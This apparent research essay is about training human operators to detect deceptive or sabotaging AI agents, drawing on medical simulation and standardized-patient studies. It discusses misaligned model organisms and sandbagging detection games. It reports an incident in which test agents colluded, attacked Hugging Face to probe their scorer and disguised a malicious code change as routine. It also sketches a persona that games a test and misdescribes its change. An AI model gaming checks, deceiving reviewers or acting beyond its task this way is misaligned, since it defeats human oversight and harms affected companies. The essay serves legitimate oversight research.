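The results could help a trainer sort the cases by difficulty. Using conversation alone, the agent identified a model that withholds information to protect animals in 60 of 64 attempts, but it succeeded in only 17 of 64 with a model that gives in to users who are wrong. Success also depended on how the model was built, ranging from 51.3% for the easiest type to 22.2% for the hardest when averaged across the tools. But people may not find the same cases difficult as the agent did, so a trainer would have to try them on a few colleagues first.

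The agent often had useful evidence but drew the wrong conclusion from it, much like the programmers who produced proof of a fault without recognizing it. In one case, summaries of earlier conversations described a model that became more and more enthusiastic as it talked, and the agent wrongly concluded that the model was flattering the user. Such records might be good material for a debriefing, because a trainee could see where the agent's reasoning went wrong without having to admit to a mistake of their own.

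The library provides at most 14 cases per trainee, because someone who has learned one model's secret can't investigate that model, or the other three with the same behaviour, afresh. All 56 models are misaligned, so the trainer would have to add harmless ones. The unaltered Llama model is an obvious candidate, but it has quirks of its own, which Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove from the altered versions. A trainee might correctly report one of these quirks and get no credit for it.

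### Why the games do not measure learning

Both games with human auditors probably taught the participants something. Marks and colleagues compare theirs to "Capture the Flag" contests, where security specialists practise breaking into computers, and say it gave practical experience. According to the later replication, methods from the game informed Anthropic's audits of real models, but this does not show that a person who had played the game would catch more misconduct than an equally skilled colleague who had not.

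Marks and colleagues studied four teams, and Taylor and colleagues studied one. Neither study compared its participants with similar people who had not practised, or tested them again later on a new model. The four teams in the Marks study also had different tools, so their results are better evidence about access than about skill. Most participants in the two studies were already specialists, whereas the payments operator may never have examined a model before.

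The game at the AI Security Institute came closest to a before-and-after test. The detecting team first played a trial round with simpler models. It generally did well, missing one underperforming model, and then learned its results. It did much worse in the main game, but the other team had made only a token effort in the trial and then built much harder models, so the decline doesn't show that practice harmed the detecting team. Its small improvement between the two phases of the main game isn't evidence of learning either, because it had new tools in the second phase and had not heard how it did in the first.

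The published models would make a controlled study of learning cheaper, but researchers would need enough overseers who hadn't seen the models.

### Villains and corner-cutters

Even a good study of that kind could mislead if the personas don't act like models that misbehave on their own. The best available comparison is an incident from July 2026, when AI agents in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to examine the agents' records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model and the rest were the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. As far as METR could tell, nobody had built the research model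 to demonstrate bad behaviour.

Each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proved it had succeeded. This was impossible for perhaps 30% to 40% of the programs in the test. Agents given those programs began looking for ways to cheat and discovered they could leave one another messages. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

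The agents seem to have been motivated mainly by wanting to learn how the test was scored. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, and it was the primary motive for about 60. They had already worked out how to produce the flags, but thought an automated scorer would read their records and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. METR understands that OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have received full marks just by submitting the flags.

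A trainer writing a villain would probably not invent this behavior. Many of the agents recognized that the attack was outside their task, and some showed scruples, but none alerted a human. One refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data, because it considered that social engineering. Some gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn about the scorer. One explained its decision to continue: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

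Attempts to deceive people were rare in the records, and the clearest ones looked mundane. One agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code with the description "Temporary CI network diagnostics; do not merge" (CI is the automatic testing of new code). A busy reviewer could easily take this for routine maintenance, and an operator trained against a hostile, scheming persona might even find it reassuring.

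METR's account covers a single incident in an unusual setting, and it has other weaknesses. The records were so long that GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, and it sometimes adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. Its first summary of that malicious change didn't make clear that the agent had been deceptive. METR may therefore have undercounted such cases, and it didn't carefully check the figures on motives. The agents also had no operator questioning them, so the incident doesn't show how they would have defended their work to one.

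Even so, it is a good reason not to base a course on personas told to be evil. Such an agent may sound cold or hint at larger plans, and trainees may learn to rely on those signs. An agent whose only goal is to get its work accepted may be friendly throughout and do most of the job properly. No known experiment has compared training on the two kinds of persona, but the sandbagging game offers some indirect support. Taylor and colleagues found that a model imitating a truly weaker one was harder to catch than a model trained on examples of instructed underperformance. Pretended incompetence looked different from real incompetence, and the same may be true of malice.

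A more realistic prompt could give the agent an ordinary aim and an obstacle. For example, the refund agent might be trying to get its change approved before the end of the day, but one of the automatic tests might contradict the company's written rules. The agent could then write code that recognizes the test and returns the expected answer, and describe the change as a tidier rounding rule. The trainer could also leave out the prompt, give an ordinary agent the contradictory task in a sealed environment, and keep the record if it cheats. This would produce real misconduct to study, but only when the agent happened to misbehave.

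Some sessions should still use deliberate saboteurs, because a malicious developer could train one. But real saboteurs might differ from those in the games. The AI Security Institute points out that a truly deceptive model would probably have to reason about when and how to underperform, which could make it easier to detect than a model trained to underperform. Taylor and colleagues add that such a model might be harder to detect if it adapted to attempts to expose it.

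Trainers could check how realistic their personas are by mixing exercise transcripts with records of real incidents and asking experienced investigators which ones were staged. If the investigators can tell easily, trainees may be learning to recognize signs of staging rather than misalignment.

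## What a score in a simulated encounter can show

Suppose an operator does well against a set of convincing personas, and the payments company wants to certify the operator to approve changes alone. Medical schools have been working out what such a score can show since the 1960s, when they began testing students on people pretending to be ill.

### From one actor to a circuit of stations

Howard Barrows, a neurologist at the University of Southern California, got part of the idea for standardized patients while managing the patients for a specialist examination. According to UMass Medical School's *Dr. Howard Barrows, MD Introduces World's 1st Standardized Patient*, one patient disliked a rough, hostile candidate and got even by moving an abnormal reflex from one foot to the other. A patient could evidently fake a neurological sign at will, and a candidate's result could depend on whether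 the patient liked them.

In 1963 Barrows taught an artist's model, Rose McWilliams, to play "Patty Dugger", a woman with multiple sclerosis who was paralysed in both legs and blind in one eye. After seeing each student, McWilliams filled in a checklist of what had happened. Barrows and a colleague, Stephen Abrahamson, published the method in 1964 as the "programmed patient". Medical schools around the country complained to the dean, and people who invited Barrows to lecture on neurology often asked him not to mention the method.

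Even with a well-coached actor, a student's mark still depended on which few cases came up. In 1975 Ronald Harden and colleagues proposed an examination in which students move round a circuit of short stations, each with a set task and a marking scheme agreed beforehand. Gleeson (2026), in *The objective structured clinical examination (OSCE) the true origins*, describes an early full-scale run in Dundee in June 1977, when more than 100 students went round 20 stations in one morning.

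A circuit for operators could have a refund change at one station, a login change at the next and sound code at several others. In Harden's design, students answered questions about a patient only after moving on, when they could no longer go back and check. This is worth copying, because a trainer who asks about partial refunds before the operator has approved or stopped the change reveals the fault.

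### Keeping the portrayal the same

How closely an actor must stick to the role depends on the purpose. Lewis, Bohnert and colleagues (2017), in *The Association of Standardized Patient Educators (ASPE) Standards of Best Practice (SOBP)*, allow more freedom in teaching than in important examinations, where they want highly repeatable behaviour so that every candidate gets the same chance. Trainers rehearse symptoms and manner with the actors, prepare them for unexpected questions, and give feedback until each actor is consistent and matches the others in the same role.

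*Standardized Patient Practices*, a survey of 61 institutions, reports that actors trained for an average of only 5.5 hours before portraying a case, with a range of 2 to 20. Research projects may require more training. *Using standardised patients to measure physicians' practice* describes five training sessions for 45 professional actors, who also had to remember which of 35 to 45 possible actions the doctor had taken.

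Trained actors can still differ in ways that affect a candidate's chances. Baig, Beran and colleagues (2014), in *Accuracy of portrayal by standardized patients*, had doctors review recordings from an examination for foreign-trained doctors in Alberta. Six actors played a woman with an ectopic pregnancy. One of them volunteered information about her symptoms to all six of her candidates in the sample, although the script told her to wait for questions, and the other five actors never did. She was also the only one whose abdomen looked properly swollen, so her candidates got two clues that the other candidates didn't.

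The paper gives this actor the highest total accuracy score of the six only because it counts unprompted disclosures as accurate portrayal. The item-by-item results are more useful than the totals.

Fatigue also affects how accurate a portrayal is. Baig and colleagues cite earlier research in which portrayals were 93.4% accurate overall, but accuracy was lowest at the start of the day and dropped after seven to ten performances.

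An AI persona may answer the same question differently each time, and its developer may replace the underlying model between examinations. Before using a persona for certification, a trainer should run it many times and have two people check the transcripts for whether the persona planted the intended fault and whether it ever volunteered a clue. The trainer would have to repeat this whenever the model changes.

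### Four steps from a performance to a certificate

Even with a perfectly consistent persona, a simulated encounter only records what one operator did in one session. An employer who issues a certificate based on that record makes further assumptions. *Validation of educational assessments* (Cook and Hatala, 2016) explains how to examine them using a framework from the measurement specialist Michael Kane, who divides the validity argument into four steps.

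| Step | What the employer assumes | Evidence needed for an operator's certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Performance to score | The score correctly records what the operator did | Independent testing of every case, including the sound ones; agreement between markers |
| Score to similar cases | The operator would do about as well on other cases of this kind | Enough cases, sampled from the faults that matter at work; a reliability figure |
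| Similar cases to real work | The operator works as well when nobody has announced a test | Comparison with results on planted cases in the ordinary queue |
| Real work to a decision | Certifying people at this score does more good than harm | Later results for people above and below the pass mark; the cost of missed faults and needless stops |

Sound cases are harder to score than sabotaged ones, because the trainer planted the fault in the sabotaged ones. An agent told to write honest code may still make an ordinary mistake, and an operator who correctly stops it would be scored as raising a false alarm. Someone therefore has to test the sound code as thoroughly as the sabotaged code.

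The trainer also has to decide what to score. In *The know-do gap in quality of health for chronic non-communicable diseases*, health workers in rural China saw an actor playing a patient with symptoms of diabetes. They covered only 17% of the recommended questions and examinations, yet 80% of those who offered a diagnosis recognized diabetes. A checklist would have given them a low score even though most of their diagnoses were right, while a score based on the diagnosis would have hidden how much they skipped. Similarly, an operator can identify a fault from one well-chosen refund. For certification, the operator's decision and the fault they name should count most, with the list of checks kept for the debriefing.

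A realistic appearance doesn't establish any of the four steps. Cook and Hatala compare relying on superficial resemblance to judging a car's speed by its colour.

A sound score can still lead to a bad decision. For example, the blood test for prostate-specific antigen is reliable and strongly associated with prostate cancer. Doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening, because it leads to unnecessary biopsies and the treatment that follows often doesn't help.

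A certificate could do similar harm if the company dropped a second reviewer because of it. After training, the operator from the first section caught 70% of faults and wrongly stopped 24% of sound work. Two untrained operators who each catch 50% and wrongly stop 10% would together catch 75% and wrongly stop 19%, if either can stop a change and their errors are independent. Their errors would probably overlap, so the pair would catch less than that, and two reviewers cost twice as much as one. The company should still compare these options before it changes its staffing.

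A score used for feedback needs less evidence than one used for certification, because a wrong score does less harm when it only leads to another practice session. *Preliminary validity evidence for a platform-specific assessment tool for robotic setup*, published in July 2026, applies Kane's steps to a test of preparing a surgical robot. It finds enough evidence to use the test for feedback, but not yet for accreditation. Persona training would start with even less evidence than that test has.

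Kane's method also requires the employer to write down its assumptions before collecting evidence and to test the most doubtful ones first. For overseers, the most doubtful assumptions are probably that a few cases can represent many and that people behave the same way in a test as at work.

### How many cases a score needs

An operator who catches the refund fault may simply know a lot about refunds. Medical educators call this problem case specificity. Students do better on some cases than others, partly because they have seen different cases before. *Script Concordance Tests*, a guide to written tests of clinical judgement, warns that solving one problem is a poor predictor of solving another. Accordingly, Newble (2004) notes in *Techniques for measuring clinical competence* that clinical examinations must be long to be highly reliable.

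Reliability here means the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between people rather than luck in which cases they were given. It runs from 0 to 1, and 0.80 is a common target when a score has consequences. According to the guide, written tests with 20 cases and 60 questions have a reliability above 0.75. *Acceptability of the 8-case objective structured clinical examination of medical students*, a Korean study, found that eight cases could exceed 0.70 if they averaged more than about 21 marked items each.

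The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how reliability rises as an examination gets longer:

R = n × r ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × r]

Here r is the reliability of a single case, n is the number of cases and R is the reliability of the whole examination. If r is 0.15 and n is 23, then R is 3.45 ÷ 4.30, or 0.80.

| Number of cases | Reliability if one case has 0.15 | Reliability if one case has 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
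| 1 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| 12 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| 23 | 0.80 | 0.88 |

These starting values are illustrative but plausible. If we take the reliability of each test to be the threshold it exceeded, running the formula backwards gives a single-case reliability of about 0.13 for the written tests and 0.23 for the Korean examination.

The coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues allows a rough estimate for people checking an AI's work. Its published counts imply that, of 35 programmers who faced two silent faults, six fixed both, 16 fixed one and 13 fixed neither. If success on one fault were unrelated to success on the other, about five would have fixed both. The correlation between the two is only about 0.11, so about 33 cases would be required. With so few people, the true correlation could easily be zero or 0.4, and the feedback between rounds may have helped some participants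 more than others. Still, these results give no reason to think that one or two sessions could identify a good overseer.

A trainer who asks ten more questions about a refund will mostly get a better measure of what the operator knows about refunds. The Korean study does recommend adding items within cases, and it found that differences between cases accounted for at most 2% of the variation in its scores. But that 2% measures whether some cases were harder for everybody. Case specificity, where different students struggle with different cases, is a separate source of variation.

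The formula also assumes that the cases are interchangeable samples of the same kind of work. Twenty-three faults in rounding rules would give a reliable score only for spotting that kind of fault. For a broader score, an employer would first have to list the kinds of fault and concealment that matter, then draw cases from across the list.

Reliability also depends on who takes the examination. In *Assessing the validity of an OSCE*, ten trainee doctors completed five stations on rare or urgent hormonal conditions. Their field of training, either endocrinology or general internal medicine, accounted for 59% of the variation in scores, while differences between doctors in the same field accounted for only 10%. An examination for overseers might likewise distinguish security specialists from new recruits but be little help in choosing between two experienced operators.

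Reliable scores are harder to get with d′, because each trainee needs enough sound cases as well as faulty ones. With 20 of each, the standard error for the operator in the first section was nearly 0.5. If that error is typical, a reliability of 0.80 would require the trainees' true d′ values to have a standard deviation of nearly 1, which is a wide spread for people doing the same job.

This may be practical for moderators, who could judge 40 short transcripts in a day. Twenty-three live sessions of 45 minutes would take an operator more than 17 hours, so an employer might spread them over several months, or use many short reviews and only a few long conversations with an agent. Medical examiners have faced the same demand on time. *Reliability analysis of the objective structured clinical examination using generalizability theory* (Trejo-Mejía, Sánchez-Mendiola and colleagues, 2016) describes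 a final examination at Mexico's national university that had 18 stations. The United States used 12 encounters of 15 minutes each in its medical licensing examination, but abandoned that part after the pandemic.

### Actors in ordinary surgeries

Testing people on more cases won't help if they behave differently when they know they're being scored. To find out whether they do, researchers have sent actors posing as patients to doctors who don't know which of their patients are actors.

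Rethans, Sturmans and colleagues (1991), in *Does competence of general practitioners predict their performance?*, sent actors posing as patients to doctors in the Dutch province of Limburg. The doctors had agreed to receive these actors at some point over three years, but did not know when, how many or with what complaints. At least a year later, the actors visited, presenting with a headache, diarrhoea, shoulder pain or diabetes. The researchers had asked the doctors to report anyone they suspected, but the doctors detected none of the actors in 156 visits.

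Five months after the visits, 34 of the doctors came to the medical school and saw the same four cases, played by different actors. This time they knew it was a test. The researchers told them to do their best and said there was no time pressure.

| Average over four cases | Ordinary surgery | Announced test |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary actions (of 68) | 37.1 | 49.1 |
| Optional actions (of 29) | 8.5 | 12.4 |
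| Superfluous actions | 9.1 | 20.3 |
| All actions | 54.7 | 81.8 |
| Total minutes | 38.7 | 55.6 |

The doctors did 49% more in the test, but about two-fifths of the increase was unnecessary under the national standards. A larger share of what they did in their own practices was necessary than in the test. The closest equivalent for an operator would be a test that raises both hits and false alarms, so d′ might change much less than the number of faults caught.

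The doctors improved by such different amounts that an employer could not use the test to find the best of them. The correlation between a doctor's total score in the surgery and in the test was −0.04, so the test gave almost no indication of who did more in practice.

That correlation is less certain than the difference in averages. With 34 doctors, its 95% interval runs from about −0.37 to 0.30, and Rethans and colleagues acknowledge that four cases are too few to generalise from. The diabetes case was a particular problem because doctors said they would normally spread such a check-up over several visits.

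Rethans and colleagues found a more encouraging correlation of 0.45 between the two settings when they divided each doctor's efficiency (the share of actions that were necessary) by the length of the consultations. They conclude that a test can have predictive value if it takes both into account. But efficiency alone had almost no correlation between the settings, whereas consultation time had one of 0.49, so the combined score may show little more than that doctors who are quick in one setting tend to be quick in the other.

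The experiment can't isolate the effect of knowing about the test either, since the doctors also worked in a different room, with more time and instructions to concentrate on quality. This hardly matters to an employer, because an announced examination for operators would probably differ from their normal work in the same ways.

Other studies also report that doctors seldom recognise the actors. *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?*, a systematic review, found three reports that gave detection rates, all low, at about 3%. In *Comparing the Quality of Direct-to-Consumer Telemedicine*, ten actors with a week's training consulted doctors in China online. The researchers recorded a detection rate of zero because no doctor voiced suspicion, but a doctor who was suspicious and kept quiet would have counted as fooled. *A systematic review of the use of unannounced standardized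 patients* (2025) found no information about detection for 48 of 128 articles, so it is unclear how well the method usually works.

### When the operator knows it is a test

An operator expects more faults in an announced test than at work. Perhaps one change in a thousand conceals a deliberate fault at work, whereas in a test it may be one in three, and the operator knows there must be some. It makes sense for them to flag changes more readily during the test, and calculating d′ corrects for that. But they may also concentrate harder and check things they would normally skip. This could raise d′ itself, and no formula can correct for extra effort that stops after the test.

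For this reason, Davidson wanted overseers to judge test statements in their normal workflow, and unannounced patients show that this can be done. The payments company could get its operators' agreement at the start of the year, then plant faulty changes in the ordinary queue and stop each one before it reached customers. It would also plant some changes that it had thoroughly checked and found sound, because it can't calculate a false-alarm rate from work of unknown quality. Operators may still resent the test despite having agreed to it months earlier, as *Simulation-based education* points out about doctors who later learn that a patient was an actor.

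A fair score would take time to accumulate. If an operator reviews 20 changes a day and one in a hundred contains a planted fault, they will see one planted fault a week and take about three months to see 12. Their results on these faults would be most useful for checking the announced examination. If operators who do well in the examination also do well on the planted changes, the company can rely on the quicker test for new recruits. Otherwise, its certificates mostly record how people behave in examinations.

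An operator who finds a fault has more reason to suspect a test than a doctor has to suspect that a patient with a headache is an actor, because deliberate sabotage is rare and real headaches are common. If one change in a thousand contains a real fault and one in a hundred a planted one, about ten in every eleven faults that reach the operator are tests, and the operator will soon work this out. They may still stop the change, because they are scored on that, but not warn anyone or look for other damage. The company should therefore also score what operators do after they stop a change, and tell them that it was a test only once they have reported it.

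## Realism and transfer in simulation training

Planting faults in the ordinary queue makes a test about as realistic as it can be, but most practice has to happen somewhere cheaper and safer, so the trainer must decide which parts of the job to reproduce. Simulation trainers call resemblance to the real job "fidelity". Medical research on physical skills mostly contradicts many trainers' assumption that higher fidelity improves transfer, which is how much of what they learned trainees carry into real work. The implications of this research for catching a deceptive agent are less clear.

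### What an exercise can resemble

A refund exercise could physically resemble the operator's workplace, with the same screen and company logo. It could also have psychological realism, meaning that it feels like work. *The continuum of simulator-based maritime training and education* (Kim, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) describes this for a simulated ship's bridge, where trainees should go through the same operations as at sea with a similar level of stress and workload. Functional correspondence would mean that the exercise presents the same cues and requires the same decisions as the job. A set of printouts might do this well if it contained everything an operator uses to judge a change, while a perfect copy of the screen would do it badly if the only sign of the fault was in a log that operators can't open at work.

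In *Reconsidering fidelity in simulation-based training* (2014), Hamstra, Brydges and colleagues want trainers to stop using the word "fidelity" because it blurs these differences. They had tried to rate the fidelity of simulators for a large review and could not agree with one another or even with their own earlier ratings. "Our agreement as a team on fidelity is horrible," one of them wrote. A mannequin's head, for example, might be a poor model for putting a tube down the windpipe but a good one for passing a tube through the nose. Another reviewer objected to rating dead animal tissue as less realistic than a plastic mannequin, since the tissue looks and behaves much more like a patient's.

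Hamstra and colleagues propose the terms "physical resemblance" and "functional task alignment", and advise designers to consider functional task alignment first. In one of their examples, trainees learned to pass a viewing instrument up the urinary tract by practising on a model made from a coffee cup and drinking straws. Experts had first worked out which features of the real procedure the model needed to reproduce. Hamstra and colleagues add that a lifelike appearance can distract trainees from what they should be learning. They don't dismiss appearance altogether, because experienced trainees may see no point in an exercise that seems crude. A senior heart surgery trainee, for instance, may get little from practising on pig valves whose tissue no longer feels right.

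### Cheap and expensive simulators

The best-known evidence is *The minimal relationship between simulation fidelity and transfer of learning* (Norman, Dore and Grierson, 2012), which reviews 24 studies that compared lifelike simulators, some costing nearly six figures, with simple ones. The trainees had learned to use a stethoscope, perform surgical techniques or manage complex emergencies such as a cardiac arrest, and each study measured clinical performance in some way. Both kinds of simulator were better than no training. Nearly all the studies found no significant advantage for the lifelike ones, and the average differences were only 1% to 2%.

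*Relative effectiveness of high‐ versus low‐fidelity simulation in learning heart sounds* (De Giovanni, Roberts and Norman, 2009) tested whether simulation training transfers to real patients. After an hour of teaching together, 37 medical students were split into two groups. One spent three hours with Harvey, a mannequin that reproduces heart sounds, and the other spent three hours with a CD. Six weeks later, both groups examined real patients. Their diagnosis scores were nearly the same (2.94 for the Harvey group and 2.84 for the CD group), as were their examination skills. The Harvey group scored higher at identifying the sounds (3.11 against 2.47), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .06). A larger study might have found a real advantage.

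In a pilot with ten students, those who had trained on Harvey identified 72% of the sounds correctly on Harvey but only 36% on the CD, while those who had trained on the CD identified 60% on both. Ten students are too few to establish much, but operators who train against one richly detailed persona could similarly become good at catching it and remain poor at catching anything else.

*The effect of simulator fidelity on procedure skill training* (Lefor, Harada and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 17 randomized studies of hands-on procedures and concluded that simple simulators were not inferior in 15 of them. In one study, a cardboard box that cost nothing did as well as a €30,000 system for practising keyhole surgery. *Fidelity in simulation-based training in diverse professions* similarly concludes that greater fidelity does not always improve transfer.

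Only three of the 17 studies went on to test people on live subjects, two on animals and one on patients. In one of the animal studies, surgeons who had practised joining blood vessels on the more realistic model did better in the live operation. The other two studies found no such advantage. Most of this evidence therefore shows that cheap simulators prepare people well for laboratory tests, but not necessarily for work.

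Extra realism can also make trainees overconfident. *High-fidelity is not superior to low-fidelity simulation but leads to overconfidence* (Massoth, Röder and colleagues, 2019) describes a trial in which 135 medical students learned resuscitation on either a simple mannequin in a ward or a lifelike one in a mock intensive care unit. Both groups gained about 4.5 points on a 20-point knowledge test and performed similarly in a staged emergency, though the group with the simple mannequin did better on a few details. Yet 41% of the students who had used the lifelike mannequin thought they were better at resuscitation than the other group, whom they had never seen at work. The same effect would be dangerous in overseers. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers were already confident about most of the faults they missed.

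Another trial offers weak evidence that realism harms learning. In *When teaching procedures in simulation, do simulation adjuncts translate to better performance?* (Yee, Bambach and colleagues, 2025), 50 doctors learned to place a balloon that stops severe bleeding in the gullet. Some began in a mock emergency room with alarms and a bloodstained towel, while others practised only in a plain classroom. About five months later, the classroom group performed the procedure better. But the overall difference was not significant (p = .16), and all the tests took place in a classroom, which may have favoured that group.

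### Why catching deceit may be different

The CD and the coffee cup worked because their designers could separate the part of the task that mattered from the patient. With a deceptive agent, the conversation is part of what matters. A heart murmur stays the same however closely a student listens, but a deceptive agent can change its story when the operator asks about the rounding rule, or produce a reassuring test result before anyone asks for it. A persona with three prepared answers would therefore lack functional correspondence, no matter how well its screen matched the real one.

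The 1% to 2% figure is therefore a reason to spend less on the screen, but it is weak evidence of how capable the persona needs to be. Norman and colleagues included emergencies that require difficult decisions, but none of their three areas was about judging whether somebody is telling the truth.

Training in communication is a closer comparison. Gent and Kainth (2022), in *Simulation-based procedure training (SBPT) in rarely performed procedures*, suggest that a banana skin may be enough for a beginner learning to stitch, whereas practising a difficult conversation calls for realistic social interaction, for example with an actor. This is sensible advice, but much of the evidence for it comes from asking trainees what they thought:

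- In *Manikins versus simulated patients in emergency medicine training*, 126 students rated actors as more realistic than mannequins for examining a patient and asking about their history. About 55% would have preferred to train with actors.
- *Comparison of the use of manikins and simulated patients* reports that trainees struggled to treat a mannequin as a real patient. It also cites evidence that health workers behave more as they do in real care when they face an actor.
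- *Perception of Realism and Acquisition of Clinical Skills* cites an earlier comparison in which actors led to better learning, especially of communication.
- In *Mannequin or standardized patient*, 104 members of hospital trauma teams saw no difference. They gave both the mannequin and the actor an average of 53 for realism, and rated what they had learned almost identically.

The trauma teams may have disagreed with the others because much of their work involves treating an injured body and talking to colleagues, so it matters less whether the patient can hold a conversation. Conversation matters more for an operator questioning an agent.

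Better evidence for simulation training would show that people use the same skills with real patients. *Using conversation analysis to inform role play and simulated interaction* describes a study in which health workers took a communication course. The skills they then used with actors did not differ significantly from those they used with real patients. Persona training would need a similar result. But the study could have missed a real difference, and its finding may not apply to misaligned AI, because most patients aren't trying to hide a mistake from their doctor.

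Feeling immersed is a poor guide to performance. In *Team performance training for medical students*, actors played the patients in every session and wore hyper-realistic suits in some of them. Students reported more stress and a stronger sense of being there when the actors wore the suits, but their teams performed better without them. The suited actors played patients with multiple injuries, so those cases may have been harder. Still, a trainer shouldn't judge a persona by how tense it makes overseers.

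### From the exercise to real results

Cook, Hatala and colleagues (2011), in *Technology-Enhanced Simulation for Health Professions Education*, provide the broadest evidence on how far simulation training carries over to work. They pooled 609 studies, with 35,226 trainees, that compared simulation with no training. The table gives the effects in standard deviations. It includes ranges because they analysed speed separately from other measures of skill and behaviour.

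| What researchers measured | All studies | Randomized trials only |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, usually in a written test | 1.20 | 0.63 |
| Skill in a test setting | 1.09 to 1.18 | 0.75 to 0.98 |
| Behaviour with real patients | 0.79 to 0.81 | 0.85 to 1.01 |
| Effects on patients | 0.50 | 0.37 |

In the randomized trials, which are more trustworthy, behaviour with patients improved about as much as skill in a test, and the benefit was much smaller only for effects on patients themselves. Across all the studies, the benefit seems to shrink steadily as the measure gets closer to real results. The pattern in the randomized trials is plausible, because a patient's recovery also depends on the illness and on everyone else involved in the treatment. But only 14 of these trials measured effects on patients, and the rows come largely from different studies of different procedures, so neither column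 shows how the same trainees performed from the classroom to the ward.

These figures are encouraging about simulation in general, but they have serious limits. Two-thirds of the studies had no comparison group and only tested people before and after training. Only about one in six measures of skill were taken on a different simulator from the one people had trained on. Cook and colleagues also left out training with standardized patients, the closest medical equivalent of a persona. Because the comparison was with no training, a cheap lecture might have achieved some of the same gains.

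Only seven studies found worse technique after simulation training. In two of them, trainees learned one procedure and were tested on another, such as gallbladder removal and then appendix removal. Similarly, a course that covers only refund faults might do little to prepare an operator to review a login change.

For the payments company, the four rows would correspond to a quiz about deceptive tricks, d′ against personas, d′ on faults planted in the ordinary queue, and losses to customers. Training would probably affect losses least, because automatic tests and other reviewers also prevent them. Serious sabotage may also be too rare for any change in losses to show up, so planted faults are the more practical measure of transfer.

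Later research on patients gives similar reasons for caution. *Evaluating the impact of simulation on patient outcomes* (Zanin, Poletto and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 16 studies from intensive care for children and newborns. Many reported improvements. In Tanzania, for example, deaths in the first 24 hours fell from 11.1 to 7.2 per 1,000 newborns after staff began practising resuscitation for three to five minutes a week. But ten of the 16 compared results before and after the training, and other parts of the care may have changed over the same period.

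The three randomized trials had mixed results. In Mexico, newborn mortality was 40% lower in the trained hospitals after eight months, once the researchers adjusted for earlier differences. A trial covering 87,204 births in Scotland found no significant improvement in the newborns' condition. In the third trial, junior doctors trained to take spinal fluid from infants injured the tissue in 25% of procedures, compared with 43% without the training, but the difference was not significant. *Progress in educational theory and translational implementation of simulation-based education* also describes the evidence on deaths and serious complications as limited, citing small samples, single hospitals and short follow-up.

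### How long the skill lasts

Research on how quickly people lose skills learned in simulation is contradictory. Gent and Kainth cite studies in which people kept a skill for 14 months and others in which they were worse after six. Most of these studies were small, and their designs differed too much to combine the results easily. Gent and Kainth also cite a review that found less decline when courses used mastery learning, in which trainees repeat a task until they reach a set standard, or deliberate practice, in which they work towards a defined goal with feedback on each attempt.

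The doctors trained by Yee and colleagues showed no significant loss of skill between their first follow-up test, about a month after training, and their second, about five months after training. However, at the end of the first test, an instructor told each doctor what they had missed, so that test probably served as a refresher.

Most of this evidence concerns medical procedures, whereas the inoculation lessons described earlier faded fastest within days. A persona course would teach both procedures and resistance to persuasion. An operator might keep the habit of processing partial refunds by hand long after losing their alertness to a persuasive explanation. To find out, the company could retest one group of operators after one month and again after six, with new faults each time, and test another group only at six months to measure how much people retain without a reminder.

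### What makes practice work

If realism often adds little, trainers need to know what else to spend money on. *Comparative effectiveness of instructional design features in simulation-based education* (2013) covers 289 studies that compared one kind of simulation training with another, rather than with no training. These are some of its results for skills, again in standard deviations.

| Feature | Added benefit | Studies | What it could mean for operators |
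|---|---|---|---|
| Range of difficulty | 0.68 | 20 | Start with obvious faults, then hide them better |
| Repeated practice | 0.68 (p = .06) | 7 | Review many changes, not one showpiece |
| Practice spread over time | 0.66 | 6 | Hold short sessions over several weeks |
| Feedback | 0.44 | 80 | Reveal the answer after every decision |
| Varied cases | 0.20 (p = .24) | 16 | Mix refunds, logins and other changes |

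More studies have tested feedback than any of the other four features. Cook and colleagues were surprised to find that courses with a lot of feedback often had smaller effects, but they compared separate studies that differed in many other ways. A direct comparison of two versions of a course is better evidence. Training in groups had a small negative effect (−0.22, p = .09), which is a weak reason to have operators make their decisions alone before discussing them.

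The result for varied cases is disappointing, but it isn't a reason to train on a single case. Norman, Muzzin and colleagues, in *Simulation in health sciences education*, expected case specificity to persist even in very realistic computer simulations, because it also occurs in real clinical work. Realism also uses money that could pay for variety. Chen, Grierson and Norman, in *Evaluating the impact of high‐ and low‐fidelity instruction*, note that lifelike simulators are more complex and usually restrict how much a condition can vary from one patient to the next. A trainer who can afford either a perfect copy of the payments system or a plain version with twenty different faults should probably choose the plain version.

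Training can become more realistic as it becomes harder. Brydges, Carnahan and colleagues (2010), in *Coordinating progressive levels of simulation fidelity to maximize educational benefit*, tested this with 45 medical students learning to insert a drip. Some used only a simple simulator, some only a lifelike one, and the rest moved from simple to lifelike. For operators, the first session might be a short piece of faulty code with no deadline and no agent to question. Later sessions could add a fluent explanation and then a queue of other work.

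### What to match in a refund session

The trainer can begin by asking people who know the job what it depends on, as the designers of the coffee-cup model did. Experienced operators could review past faults and list the signs that revealed each one, what they had to decide, and how long they had. The exercise should reproduce the items on that list.

A simulation needs to match real work most closely in the evidence it gives trainees. They should see the same code, test results and logs as they would at work, and be able to issue a refund themselves. If operators can't normally read the agent's private reasoning, trainees shouldn't see it until the debriefing, or they will learn to rely on something they won't have at work. The persona should also answer unexpected questions roughly as well as the company's real agent does.

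By the end of the course, training should put operators under the same time pressure as the job. An operator who has an hour in training but ten minutes at work may practise checks that they will never have time to do. Beginners can reasonably start without a time limit, but any score meant to predict performance at work should come from sessions at normal speed, with other changes waiting for review.

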